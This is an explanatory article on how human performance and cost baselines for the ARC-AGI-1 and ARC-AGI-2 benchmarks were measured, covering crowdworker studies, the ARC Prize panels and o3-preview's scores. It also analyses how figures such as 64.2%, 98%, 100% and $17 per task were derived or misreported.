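# Human performance and cost baselines on the ARC-AGI benchmarks

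## ARC tasks and the first human scores, 2019 to 2023

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of visual puzzles that test whether a person or a computer program can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published it in 2019. It was later renamed ARC-AGI, after "artificial general intelligence", and has been called ARC-AGI-1 since the sequels ARC-AGI-2 (2025) and ARC-AGI-3 (2026) came out. All three are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI.

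The claim that ARC tasks are hard for AI held up for roughly five years on ARC-AGI-1. The winning program in the first public competition, in 2020, solved about a fifth of the hidden test tasks, and the best score at the end of 2023 was still only a third. That gap has since closed, and *PotARCin* (2026), a paper on whether solvers of these puzzles really learn the rules, describes the benchmark as nearly saturated. The claim that the tasks are easy for people depends on human testing, and researchers did very little of it in the early years.

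### What a task looks like

An ARC task shows the solver a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three. Each pair has an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver has to infer the rule from these examples, then draw the matching output for a new input grid. *Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021) used a simple task as a tutorial for its participants. The input contains a red line and a cyan line. To produce the output, the solver extends the red line horizontally and the cyan line vertically, and uses yellow for the cell where they cross.

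The solver draws that output from scratch, choosing its height and width (each from 1 to 30 cells) and one of ten colours for every cell. One wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Most tasks have a single test pair, which is a new input with a hidden correct output, but a few have more, and the solver must get them all right. The tasks require what Chollet calls Core Knowledge (a sense of objects, small numbers, symmetry and basic geometry), most of which children have before the age of four. They don't require language or facts about the world.

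Chollet originally allowed three attempts per test input, with only "correct" or "incorrect" as feedback, to account for accidental errors and tasks that might be slightly ambiguous. The 2020 competition also allowed three. By 2024 the limit was two, and later AI scores on ARC-AGI-1 are based on two attempts. The crowdworker studies before 2024 gave people three, so their results are slightly generous compared with modern AI scores.

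ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 tasks, which Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, divide as follows:

| Set | Tasks | Who sees them |
|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400, easier | Everyone |
| Public evaluation | 400, harder | Everyone |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100, harder | Companies whose models take the test |
| Private evaluation | 100, harder | No outside party |

In 2019, Chollet counted 200 private tasks, and the benchmark had no semi-private set. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the benchmark, introduced a semi-private set in mid-2024, with 100 tasks it had selected by hand. Judging by the totals, these tasks seem to have come from the original 200.

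The training tasks are easier than the evaluation tasks, which matters a good deal when interpreting human scores.

### Why the benchmark needs a human score

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data or by building in the knowledge by hand. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. To compare two systems by this definition, both must be able to learn the tasks and reach the same fixed level of skill, and they should start from similar knowledge. The more intelligent system is the one that reaches that level with less experience.

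ARC limits experience to a handful of examples per task and tries to limit starting knowledge to what all people share. Researchers must test people to find out what level of skill they reach under these conditions. If people can't reach 95% from the same examples, a program's score of 80% doesn't show that it lacks anything people have.

Chollet claimed, loosely, that a typical human could solve most of the evaluation set with no training. His evidence was that at least one of three "high-IQ humans", working independently, had solved each task. This is decent evidence that people can solve the tasks, but almost none about a typical human, because the three were not typical and the result combines their successes instead of giving any one person's score. Chollet hoped to collect a proper sample later. Five years on, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million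 Reasoning Challenge* that she was surprised that nobody, as far as she knew, had tested the claim.

### Three kinds of human score

Part of the trouble is that one round of human testing can produce several quite different percentages. Suppose three people try the same five tasks:

| Tester | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | solved | solved | solved | solved | – | 80% |
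| Ben | solved | solved | – | – | solved | 60% |
| Cleo | solved | solved | – | – | – | 40% |
| **Number who solved it** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

The *average score* is the share of attempted tasks that a typical tester solves, here 60%. *One person's score* on the whole set ranges from 40% to 80%, depending on the tester. The *solvability rate* is the share of tasks that at least one person in the group solved. It is 100%, although nobody solved every task. A stricter solvability rate, which counts only tasks that at least two people solved, would be 40%.

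The solvability rate also rises with the number of testers. If a fraction *p* of the population can solve a task, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen testers solves it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a task that 30% of people can solve, this chance is 30% with one tester, 66% with three, and 97% with ten. If ten people tried each task in a benchmark of such tasks, almost all the tasks would count as "solvable by humans", while the average score would still be 30%.

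The solvability rate is the right measure for checking that a puzzle isn't broken, and the average score for judging whether a program does better than an ordinary person.

### The first measurements

The best-known early figures are also the least documented. Chollet and colleagues report in a single sentence that two people tried the original private evaluation tasks, scored 97% and 98%, and together solved 100%. The 100% is the share of tasks that at least one of them solved.

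The sentence does not give the two people's backgrounds, how they were recruited, how long they took or how many attempts they had. It is also unclear whether they belonged to the group of three from 2019. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the next annual report, repeats the numbers without identifying the pair. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* concludes that they were probably not chosen at random or representative, and the other data support that. Crowdworkers failed about one in six tasks in a much easier selection, so two people who each failed at most one in thirty of the hard tasks were well above average.

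The table that ARC Prize (2025) published at the launch of ARC-AGI-2 also gives a human figure of 98% on ARC-AGI-1, with the label "Human panel (at least 2 humans)". A note under the table gives the public evaluation set as the source. If the label and note are accurate, this figure is the share of tasks the panel could solve, on a different set of tasks from the second tester's, and it matches that tester's score only by coincidence.

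Johnson and colleagues at New York University ran the first study with a described method. They recruited 95 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They drew 40 tasks at random from part of the public training set and gave each person ten, so about 23 people tried each task. Participants first had to solve a tutorial puzzle and pass a short quiz on the instructions. They then had three attempts at each task and learned only whether each answer was right. Each person earned $7.50 plus a possible $1 bonus, or 75 to 85 cents per task attempted.

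On average, people solved 83.8% of their tasks, at about three minutes each. The abstract of the March 2021 preprint of *Fast and flexible* gives 80% and the published version gives 84%, which is why both numbers are in circulation. Results varied widely. The most common score was ten out of ten, but only 38% of people solved the hardest task. Each task was solved by at least one person, so the same data give an average score of 84% and a solvability rate of 100%.

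The 84% figure later became a general human baseline. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested in 2024 that an average person would do poorly on ARC, Chollet replied that "average humans" had tried it and scored about 85, according to Patel's transcript, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Patel guessed that these were Mechanical Turk workers and doubted that they represent the median human. That doubt is fair, but the choice of tasks is probably a bigger problem. Johnson and colleagues used only training tasks with a single test input and an output grid no larger than 15 by 15. Both limits had good practical reasons, since participants drew their answers by hand in a web browser, but they probably made the sample easier.

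Johnson and colleagues also looked at how the program that won the 2020 competition did on their 40 tasks. It solved 57.5% of them, compared with 21% of the hidden test tasks, which gives a rough idea of how much easier the 40 were. The gap doesn't translate directly into human difficulty, because the program's successes correlated only weakly with people's (a rank correlation of 0.35), and its author may have tuned it on the public training tasks. But it is large enough that the 84% human score shouldn't be applied to the evaluation sets. The 2024 ARC Prize competition offered its grand prize for 85% on the private set, which is close to the average human score on Johnson and colleagues' easier tasks.

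The largest human study of the period used entirely new puzzles. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) wanted to know whether a solver that gets one puzzle about a concept such as "inside and outside" right has grasped the concept or only found a trick for that grid. They wrote ten tasks for each of 16 concepts, with three test inputs per task, for a total of 480 inputs. They recruited 482 people from Mechanical Turk and Prolific, a similar platform, and excluded 67 of them for giving nonsensical explanations or failing the simplest tasks. Some filter was necessary because people could pretend to fail every puzzle to get paid quickly, but filtering also raises the average score. Most of the remaining 415 people saw 17 tasks, with three attempts at each.

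Human accuracy ranged from 83% on the concept "order" to 97% on "clean up", with an unweighted average of about 91% over the 16 concepts. These scores are averages over single test inputs. Each person saw only one of a task's three inputs, so the study did not measure how often someone would get all three right, as the ARC rule requires. Many wrong answers were careless slips, such as a grid one row too large, or showed that the person had understood the concept but misapplied it.

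Moskvichev and colleagues deliberately made their tasks easier than Chollet's because they thought the original corpus might be too hard to reveal gradual progress in AI. The 2020 winning program's average of about 51% on ConceptARC again shows the difference. The 91% therefore can't be used as a score on ARC either. Neither can the 88% that Moskvichev and colleagues quote from a 2022 study of ARC puzzles. Participants in that study worked from another person's written instructions and never saw the example grids, so they did not have to discover the rule, which is the hard part.

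At the end of 2023, the only two human scores on the evaluation tasks came from two unidentified people, both tested on the private set. The 400 public evaluation tasks had no average human score. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) set out to measure one in *H-ARC* because nobody knew whether people could still score 84% on tasks that researchers believed to be much harder.

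## 2024: the New York University crowdworker study and the first AI score above it

In *H-ARC*, crowdworkers solved an average of 64% of the harder public evaluation tasks with three attempts, and 60% with the two attempts that AI systems get. Both figures are below the earlier 84%. OpenAI's o3-preview model scored above both before the end of the year. The significance of that result depends on what the human figures count, which later papers and tables have often left out when reusing them.

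### How the study worked

LeGris and colleagues recruited 1,729 workers from Mechanical Turk through CloudResearch, a service that tries to improve the quality of Mechanical Turk data. Of these, 783 worked on the training set and 946 on the evaluation set. Each person got five tasks drawn at random from one set, except for the first 241 people on the training set, who got ten. LeGris and colleagues then halved the number so that fewer people would quit. On average, about twelve people worked on each training task and ten on each evaluation task. The training-set data extends what Johnson and colleagues had collected on 40 tasks, so the two studies aren't independent.

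The procedure was much like that of Johnson and colleagues' study, with a practice puzzle, a quiz, and three attempts per task, each marked right or wrong. Participants also had to describe the rule in words. Individual tasks had no time limit, and a session on the evaluation set took 29 minutes on average. Participants received $10, plus $1 if they had solved one randomly chosen task and described its rule adequately, so their pay depended little on how many puzzles they solved.

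LeGris and colleagues used only the first test input of each task. About 5% of evaluation tasks have more than one, so the human scores are slightly inflated.

### What people scored

| Attempts allowed | Evaluation set, average | Range allowing for dropouts | Evaluation tasks solved by at least one person | Training set, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 47.8% | 41.6–54.6% | 95.8% | 59.9% |
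| Two | 60.2% | 52.4–65.4% | 97.8% | 72.6% |
| Three | 64.2% | 55.9–68.9% | 98.8% | 76.2% |

The training-set average of 76.2% is about eight points below Johnson and colleagues' figure, which confirms that their 40 tasks were easier than the set they came from. People scored another twelve points lower on the evaluation set, and it isn't clear why. Its output grids are larger, but grid size was unrelated to human accuracy within that set. LeGris and colleagues suspect that its rules are harder to infer, and people who solved these tasks did spend longer thinking before they acted.

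The two-attempt row is the right one to compare with AI scores, although the match isn't exact. People in H-ARC knew their first answer was wrong before they tried again. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI version as two independent runs, where one correct answer is enough. People gained 12 points from their second attempt, while the best program in LeGris and colleagues' comparison, which Ryan Greenblatt built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, gained 3.5 points and reached 42%.

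About a quarter of the evaluation-set participants quit before finishing, compared with 11% on the training set. Their missing answers would have made up 13.3% of the evaluation data. To estimate the possible effect, LeGris and colleagues drew random tasks to bring each of these people up to five, then ran 1,000 simulations counting all the added tasks as failures and 1,000 counting them all as successes. The simulations gave solve rates of 55.9% and 68.9%. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same results. If people solved 64.2% of the 86.7% of tasks they did answer, the overall rate would be 0.867 × 64.2 ≈ 55.7% if they failed all the others, and 55.7 + 13.3 = 69.0% if they solved them all.

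LeGris and colleagues consider both extremes somewhat unrealistic, since people may also have left because of technical trouble or lack of time. But people quit more than twice as often on the harder set, so difficulty probably made some of them quit. If so, the average for everyone who started is more likely to be a little below 64% than above it. The range covers only the uncertainty caused by people quitting, so it is not a confidence interval and doesn't predict how a different group of people would do.

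Individual results varied widely. Of the evaluation-set participants, 33.8% solved every task they tried and 16.7% solved none. If everyone had the same 64% chance on each of five tasks, about 11% would solve all five and fewer than 1% would solve none. People who quit early inflate both groups, because a perfect score or a zero is more likely on one or two tasks, but they would not account for either figure even if they had all quit after a single task. The workers must have differed a lot in ability, effort or both, so the average of about 64% only partly describes a typical worker.

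### Performance and competence

For 790 of the 800 public tasks, or 98.8% of each set, at least one person found the solution within three attempts, and for more than 90%, at least three people did. LeGris and colleagues therefore distinguish performance from competence. Performance is how a Mechanical Turk worker "will typically do at the given pay rate". It might change if the study paid only for correct answers, put people under time pressure or drew on a broader population. Competence is whether any human can solve the task in principle, and LeGris and colleagues expect measures of it to hold up better over time.

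The 98.8% figure is a solvability rate, so it describes the competence of a pool of people, not of any one worker. LeGris and colleagues nevertheless call it "human best" and liken it to the expert standard once used for chess and Go programs, even though a chess champion is one person. They also point out that the figure is a minimum, since it would probably rise with more than ten people per task.

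The gap between AI and humans depends heavily on which of the two measures is used. With two attempts, Greenblatt's program was 18 points behind the average worker and 56 points behind the pool. LeGris and colleagues counted 225 evaluation tasks that only humans solved and two that only the program solved, but this compares one program with about ten people per task.

A later study gives some idea of how much average scores on the same puzzles can vary with the participants and testing conditions. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, picked 75 training-set tasks by hand and called the collection CogARC. They first tested 40 people recruited from a university job board, who earned $30 and worked while an experimenter supervised by video call. With three attempts per task, these people averaged 89.5%. Mechanical Turk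 workers then tried the same tasks unsupervised, with two hours to do as many as they could, for $5 plus 10 to 20 cents per solved puzzle. They averaged 80.1%. The two groups differed in people, supervision, pay and screen layout, so the nine-point gap can't be attributed to any one of these.

Ahn and colleagues consider their 80.1% broadly consistent with H-ARC's 76.2% on the training set. They excluded 13 of 233 workers for solving ten puzzles or fewer, whereas H-ARC's average includes people who solved nothing. Counting those 13 as zeros would have lowered the average to about 76%. The close match is partly luck, since Ahn and colleagues used a selection of tasks and only participants aged 18 to 35.

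CogARC's one advantage over H-ARC is that most of its online workers attempted at least 70 tasks, enough to make their individual scores meaningful. Those scores ranged from 13.7% to 100%. People also got faster but slightly less accurate with practice, which suggests that H-ARC's short sessions did not lower scores much. Both CogARC experiments used training tasks, though, so their results can't replace H-ARC's figures for the evaluation set.

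### How 64.2% and 98% entered the tables

LeGris and colleagues published their data in *Scientific Data* in 2025 as *A Comprehensive Behavioral Dataset for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*. The abstract no longer includes accuracy figures. A *Correction* followed that August. LeGris and colleagues still count 1,729 participants on the project's website, and Beger and colleagues cite the journal version for an average of 64%, so the main result appears to be unchanged.

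The table ARC Prize published in March 2025 lists the "Human panel (average)" score on ARC-AGI-1 as 64.2%. According to the note below it, every score is for two attempts, but 64.2% is the three-attempt average. The two-attempt average is 60.2%.

*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) treats the puzzles as images and trains a small model on ARC data alone. The best version scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1, just above the 60.2% that the paper uses as the human average but almost four points below ARC Prize's figure. *EasyARC* (2025), which introduces a set of simpler puzzles for AI models that can process images, gives an even higher human average for ARC, 73.3% to 77.2%. This is H-ARC's dropout range for the training set, but the paper doesn't specify the set.

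The source of the 98% in ARC Prize's table is less clear. It may be H-ARC, in which workers collectively solved 97.8% of the public evaluation tasks within two attempts. That figure rounds to 98%, fits the word "panel", and matches the table's note about the public set and the two-attempt rule. However, the label specifies "at least 2 humans", and the 97.8% includes tasks that only one person solved. ARC Prize would also have had to take the average from H-ARC's three-attempt results and the 98% from its two-attempt results. *ARC Prize 2024*, by Chollet and colleagues, cites H-ARC's three-attempt solvability rate, rounded to 99%.

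The other candidate is the early tester who scored 98% on the private tasks, whom *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* treats as the source. Chollet and colleagues had cited this score before the table came out. The Foundation's leaderboard has also listed 98% on ARC-AGI-1 under the name "Stem Grad", which sounds more like an individual than a panel. If this explanation is correct, the table misstates both the number of people and the set of tasks.

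Neither candidate source for the 98% figure fits all the evidence. The tester seems slightly more likely, mainly because the Foundation was already using that number. The figure isn't an average in either case. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* lists it as "best human", which is accurate only if it came from the tester.

### o3-preview

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024. It is a reasoning model, meaning it generates a long series of intermediate steps before answering. ARC Prize had tested an early version, now known as o3-preview, on the 100 semi-private tasks. It scored 75.7% with less computing power and 87.5% with more, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The best score in that year's competition, on the private set, had been 55.5%.

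The smaller run used six samples per task, and the larger one used 1,024. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Melanie Mitchell takes this to mean that OpenAI ran the same prompt that many times and submitted the most common answer.

This was expensive, but the exact price is uncertain because OpenAI never released this version. ARC Prize has estimated it from the prices of related models and revised the estimate as those prices changed. Mitchell reported $20 per task for the smaller run and several thousand dollars for the larger. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives $200 and $20,000. Since December 2025 ARC Prize has used a price of $80 per million tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes), which gives $26 and $4,560. The runs are easier to compare by token count, which was 33.5 million for 100 puzzles in the smaller run and 5.7 billion in the larger.

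The 75.7% and 64.2% scores come from different puzzles, and Chollet, Knoop and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden tasks had no official human baseline. But ARC Prize also ran o3-preview on the 400 public evaluation tasks, which H-ARC also used, and it scored 82.8% and 91.5%. With two attempts, the average worker scored 60.2% on these tasks and the pool of workers scored 97.8%.

Even this comparison may favor o3-preview, because the public tasks had been online for five years and some may have been in its training data. OpenAI had also deliberately trained the model on 75% of the public training set. Its scores on the semi-private tasks were seven and four points lower than on the public ones. But the average worker would have to score about 15 points higher on the semi-private tasks than on the public ones to match o3-preview's 75.7%, and there is no sign that the semi-private tasks are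 that much easier, so it is fairly safe to conclude that o3-preview did better than the average crowdworker.

Accounts from the time used different figures for human performance. Mitchell put the average at about 85%, an estimate from training tasks. By that standard, only the larger run beat the average person. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues wrote that o3-preview had surpassed "the nominal human baseline" but gave no number for it. Both runs scored below the 98% figure, whatever its source. The larger run left about 9% of the public tasks unsolved, and ARC Prize described those unsolved tasks as straightforward for humans.

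Beger and colleagues also apply the distinction between performance and competence to AI. They gave three models, including the version of o3 that OpenAI later released, the puzzles from ConceptARC and asked for the rule as well as the output grid. With one attempt and the grids presented as text, o3 got up to 77.1% right, compared with 73.0% for people. But the models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the number representing their colour, and removing the first two. This rule worked on the examples but failed on the test. When the models saw the puzzles as images, their accuracy fell sharply (to 5.6% for o3 at the same effort setting, without programming tools), but many of their rules were still right. A score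 can therefore overstate or understate what a model has understood, just as H-ARC's average may understate what its workers could do.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested. The released model scored 53% on the semi-private tasks at its medium setting, below the 60.2% that crowdworkers had averaged on the public tasks.

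## 2025: human testing for ARC-AGI-2 and the figure of $17 per task

For ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation measured human performance itself by paying about 400 members of the public in San Diego to try the candidate tasks in person. The launch table lists an average human score of 60% and a "human panel" score of 100%, both at $17 per task. The panel score is the share of tasks that at least some participants could solve. The $17 is probably the cost per solved task, whereas AI costs cover every task a system tries.

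The puzzles have the same format as in ARC-AGI-1, but they usually combine several rules. In one, coloured rectangles with holes act as a key, and each shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. The solver first has to notice that the rectangles stand for something. Chollet and colleagues wanted every task to need some deliberate thought, because people could solve many ARC-AGI-1 tasks almost immediately.

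### The sessions

The study had 407 participants, some of whom came more than once, for a total of 515 sessions of 90 minutes each. They worked alone at computers in a conference room, with at most 34 people present at a time. After a short survey and a tutorial, they received tasks in random order. Each person got $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for every task solved.

The Foundation deliberately prepared more tasks than it needed. The May 2025 announcement by Chollet and colleagues gives a total of 1,417 candidate tasks, and the paper gives 1,848 test pairs. Participants made 13,405 attempts at these pairs and solved 8,277. In an average session, a participant tried 26 pairs and solved 16.

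An "attempt" here is any view of a task that lasted more than five seconds, so looking at a task for ten seconds and moving on counts as a failed attempt.

Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between participants' performance and anything they reported about themselves, including occupation and experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles. They take this as a sign that the tasks measure general problem-solving. It at least suggests that people don't need to be programmers to solve them. But the paper doesn't explain how the Foundation recruited participants, and people who sign up for 90 minutes of paid puzzles may not be typical of the public.

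### The two-solver rule

A candidate task passed if at least two people solved one or more of its test pairs within two attempts. A task with several test pairs could therefore pass even if two people each solved only part of it. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), a paper about an AI solver, reports that 45 of the 120 public evaluation tasks have more than one test input.

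Chollet and colleagues also describe a final validation, in which two outside testers "completed every task" in the three evaluation sets. If "completed" means that they solved every test pair, this validation closes the gap left by partial solutions. But the passage refers to a chart of results from the main study, so it may describe that testing rather than a new round. Reviewers at the Foundation also solved some tasks that they had not written themselves.

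The rule covers the public, semi-private and private evaluation sets, which have 120 tasks each, but not all of the 1,000 public training tasks. The Foundation put tasks that most people found easy into the training set, along with some that it had not fully tested on people.

The Foundation calculated the share of participants who solved each evaluation task completely, then divided the tasks into sets whose average human accuracy differed by at most one percentage point. On ARC-AGI-1, the public evaluation tasks had turned out easier than the private ones, which made scores on the two hard to compare. The balancing should mostly fix this, but with about seven attempts per test pair, chance alone could leave a true difference of around two points between sets that look identical in the data. Tasks that are equally hard for humans may not be equally hard for AI, but Chollet and colleagues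 say on the benchmark's website that they also used AI tests in the balancing.

### What "100%" means

Every evaluation task has at least two human solvers because the Foundation removed the tasks that had fewer. This selection guaranteed the 100% figure, which doesn't mean that any person or pair of people scored 100%.

How much the rule guarantees depends on the number of testers. If a share *p* of people can solve a task and *n* people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is

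1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

If one person in nine can solve a task and nine people try it, there is about a 35% chance that nobody solves it and a 39% chance that exactly one person does. That leaves a 26% chance that at least two people solve it and the task passes. The chance of passing rises to 86% if a third of people can solve the task, and to 98% if half can. The rule therefore keeps most tasks that many people can do, but it also keeps some that very few can.

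Tasks included by luck also look easier than they are. A task that one in nine people can solve passes only if at least two of its nine testers solve it, so its recorded solve rate will be at least 22%, which is double the true rate.

The number of tasks that passed by luck depends on how many hard candidates there were. A LessWrong author counted more than 300 tasks in the paper's chart that fewer than two people had solved. If at least half of the public could solve each candidate, only about 2% of candidates would have had fewer than two solvers with nine testers each, or 6% with seven, which is well under 100 tasks. So the original pool must have contained many tasks that most people can't solve, and some of them probably passed.

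A low human solve rate may also reflect a puzzle's ambiguity rather than its depth. ARC Prize explained at the launch that some tasks are deliberately ambiguous and need two guesses. A perfect solver can submit both answers if the examples fit two equally well, but will fail a third of the time if they fit three. The two-solver rule doesn't reliably exclude tasks with three equally good answers, because some testers will happen to choose the intended one. Nobody has shown that ARC-AGI-2 has many such tasks.

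The Foundation defends its standard by saying it only claims the tasks are solvable by people with no special training. Two independent solvers are decent evidence for that, and better than the single solver that H-ARC's solvability rate required. AI systems also get two attempts. The testing was stricter than the leaderboard makes it look. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* quotes the leaderboard's comment on the 100% entry as "At least two humans out of ~400 solved it". This sounds as though 400 people tried each task, but in the January 2026 version of their paper, Chollet and colleagues put the number at between two and ten.

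That is a good reason to call the tasks feasible, but not to use 100% as the score of a human test-taker. Many readers will assume it is one if it appears in a table of test-takers.

### Five different averages

The Foundation has published four averages from this testing, and the LessWrong author has calculated a fifth.

| Average | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Launch table, March 2025 | "Human panel (average)", with a note that scores are for the semi-private set and two attempts |
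| 62% | ARC-AGI-2 paper | Successful attempts at all candidate test pairs, including those later discarded |
| 66% | ARC-AGI-2 paper | May 2025: share of attempted tasks that the average person solved. January 2026: share of attempted test pairs that people solved |
| 75% | ARC-AGI-2 paper | May 2025: average share of people who solved each final test pair. January 2026: success rate "by task" |
| 53% or less | LessWrong calculation | Average number of solvers per semi-private task, divided by the number of testers |

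Only the 62% figure is easy to check, since 8,277 divided by 13,405 is 61.7%. The 60% figure was published in March 2025 without an explanation. Testing continued until May, so the 60% figure probably excludes the last round.

The 66% and 75% figures describe the tasks that remained after selection. Chollet and colleagues originally defined the 66% as an average over people, then changed it in January 2026 to a pooled rate over test pairs without changing the number. The two calculations don't necessarily give the same result. ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, the documentation for the puzzle files, however, gives 66% as the average on the public evaluation tasks.

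The 66% and 75% can both be correct because tasks had different numbers of testers. If ten people try one task and five solve it, while two people try another and both solve it, the average of the two solve rates is 75%, but only seven of the twelve attempts (58%) succeeded. The 75% may also include the easier training tasks. Solve rates varied a great deal from task to task, but *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on these benchmarks, wrongly treats the average as if roughly 75% of participants had solved every task.

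The LessWrong author calculated the 53% from the paper's chart, which shows about 4.8 solvers per semi-private task. The May 2025 announcement says that 9 to 10 people attempted each task, so 4.8 solvers would be 53% of nine testers or 48% of ten.

The reported "9-10 participants" per task may be the number of test-pair attempts per task, since dividing the 13,405 attempts by the 1,417 tasks gives 9.5. Someone who tried both pairs of a two-pair task would then count twice. Dividing by the 1,848 test pairs instead gives about 7.3 attempts per pair, and 4.8 out of 7.3 is 66%, the same as the published average. The later statement that between two and ten people attempted each task also fits this reading better, because an average of 9.5 with a maximum of ten would require nearly every task to have close to ten participants.

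This is a reconstruction from a chart that is hard to read precisely, and the number of testers varied, so the exact agreement with 66% is probably partly luck. But 53% looks too low. The most reasonable human average to compare with an AI score on the evaluation sets is between 60% and 66%. ARC Prize has since released human-testing data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and AI models. Counting the testers and solvers of each public evaluation task there would be a better check than working backwards from the chart.

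People and AI systems also get credit in slightly different ways. The documentation counts a task as solved only if all its test outputs are correct, but AI systems can earn partial credit. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), their score is the fraction of test inputs they answer correctly in each task, averaged over all tasks. A human average over test pairs is therefore more comparable to an AI score than one that requires complete tasks.

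All of these averages may understate what people could do with more patience. Participants had a total of 90 minutes rather than a set number of tasks, and earned $5 for each one they solved. The average person solved a task about every seven minutes, so anyone trying to maximize their earnings should have skipped tasks that looked likely to take much longer. Chollet and colleagues observed that most people worked through the tasks in order, as instructed, and occasionally went back to one they hadn't solved. Some skipping clearly happened, but its effect on the averages is unknown. Skipping would also have made it harder for a task to meet the two-solver rule.

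### How long people take

The published solving times disagree by more than the scores do:

| Puzzles | Time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 candidates | 2.3 minutes | Median per attempted test pair |
| ARC-AGI-2 candidates | 2.2 minutes | Median for successfully completed tasks |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2.7 minutes | Average time to complete a task |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About 5 minutes | Average time to solve a task, no method given |
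| ARC-AGI-1 | About 30 seconds | Average time to solve a task, no method given |
| ARC-AGI-1 training set | 4 min 19 s | H-ARC average per attempt |
| ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set | 6 min 39 s | H-ARC average per attempt |

The first three figures come from the ARC-AGI-2 paper and are compatible, since a few slow solvers raise an average above the median. The 5 minutes and 30 seconds come from the Foundation's later paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Five minutes can't be the average for everything people tried, because an average session covered about 20 tasks, which would take 100 minutes at that rate. It might be right for the evaluation tasks alone, since the candidate tasks also included easier puzzles that ended up in the training set.

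The figure of 30 seconds is harder to believe. LeGris and colleagues estimated thinking time by adding up the pauses of at least five seconds between people's actions and subtracting the time spent writing. In attempts at tasks that people eventually solved, this came to 1 minute 6 seconds on the training set and 1 minute 37 seconds on the evaluation set, not including the time needed to draw the answer. Perhaps a practised solver can see the rule in 30 seconds, but the figure doesn't fit the data as an average for ordinary people submitting complete answers. Neither does the suggestion that ARC-AGI-2 tasks take ten times as long.

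H-ARC's times are probably somewhat too high. Five evaluation tasks at 6 minutes 39 seconds each would take 33 minutes, but the average session lasted 29 minutes, including the written descriptions. Its participants also had no time limit and little reason to hurry, so H-ARC's longer times don't show that the older puzzles are harder.

### Where the $17 comes from

ARC Prize says it based the $17 on the attendance fee and the $5 reward but doesn't show the calculation, so the following is a rough reconstruction from the session totals. Candidate tasks had about 1.3 test pairs each, so 16 solved pairs correspond to roughly 12 solved tasks. A person who solved 12 tasks received $60 in rewards on top of the $115 to $150 fee, or $14.60 to $17.50 per solved task. The published figure falls near the top of this range, which suggests that it is a cost per solved task.

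AI costs on the leaderboard cover all the tasks a system tries, including those it gets wrong. If the human figure also included failed tasks, the same pay would be spread over about 20 attempted tasks, and the cost would fall to between $9 and $11 per task.

The panel's 100% cost more than $17 per task because it required several people per task. Fees for 515 sessions come to between $59,000 and $77,000, and rewards for about 6,300 solved tasks add $32,000. Dividing the total by the 1,417 candidate tasks gives $64 to $77 per task.

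| Human cost | Per task |
|---|---|
| Published by ARC Prize | $17 |
| Reconstructed, per solved task | $14.60–17.50 |
| Reconstructed, per attempted task | $8.75–10.50 |
| Reconstructed, all testers' pay per candidate task | $64–77 |
| ARC Prize's estimate of the "true limit" | $2–5 |
| H-ARC, per assigned task | $2.00–2.20 |
| H-ARC, per solved task | $3.10–3.40 |

Nobody, therefore, paid $17 per task for a 100% score. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* nonetheless treats "100.0% at $17/task" as a target that AI has yet to reach at a comparable cost. The leaderboard lists the two figures together, which encourages that reading.

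The Foundation thinks human problem-solving can cost less than $17 per task. It had set the attendance fee to encourage people to come, and even so only 70% of those who registered did. Its estimate of $2 to $5 per task has no published derivation but is plausible. At those rates, a person who solved 12 tasks in 90 minutes would earn $16 to $40 an hour, compared with the $117 to $140 an hour that participants earned.

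H-ARC provides some independent support, although its puzzles were easier. Its base pay comes to $2 per assigned task. At a 64% success rate, that is about $3.10 per solved task, or a little over $3.40 if everyone earned the $1 bonus. These figures assume that nobody quit early.

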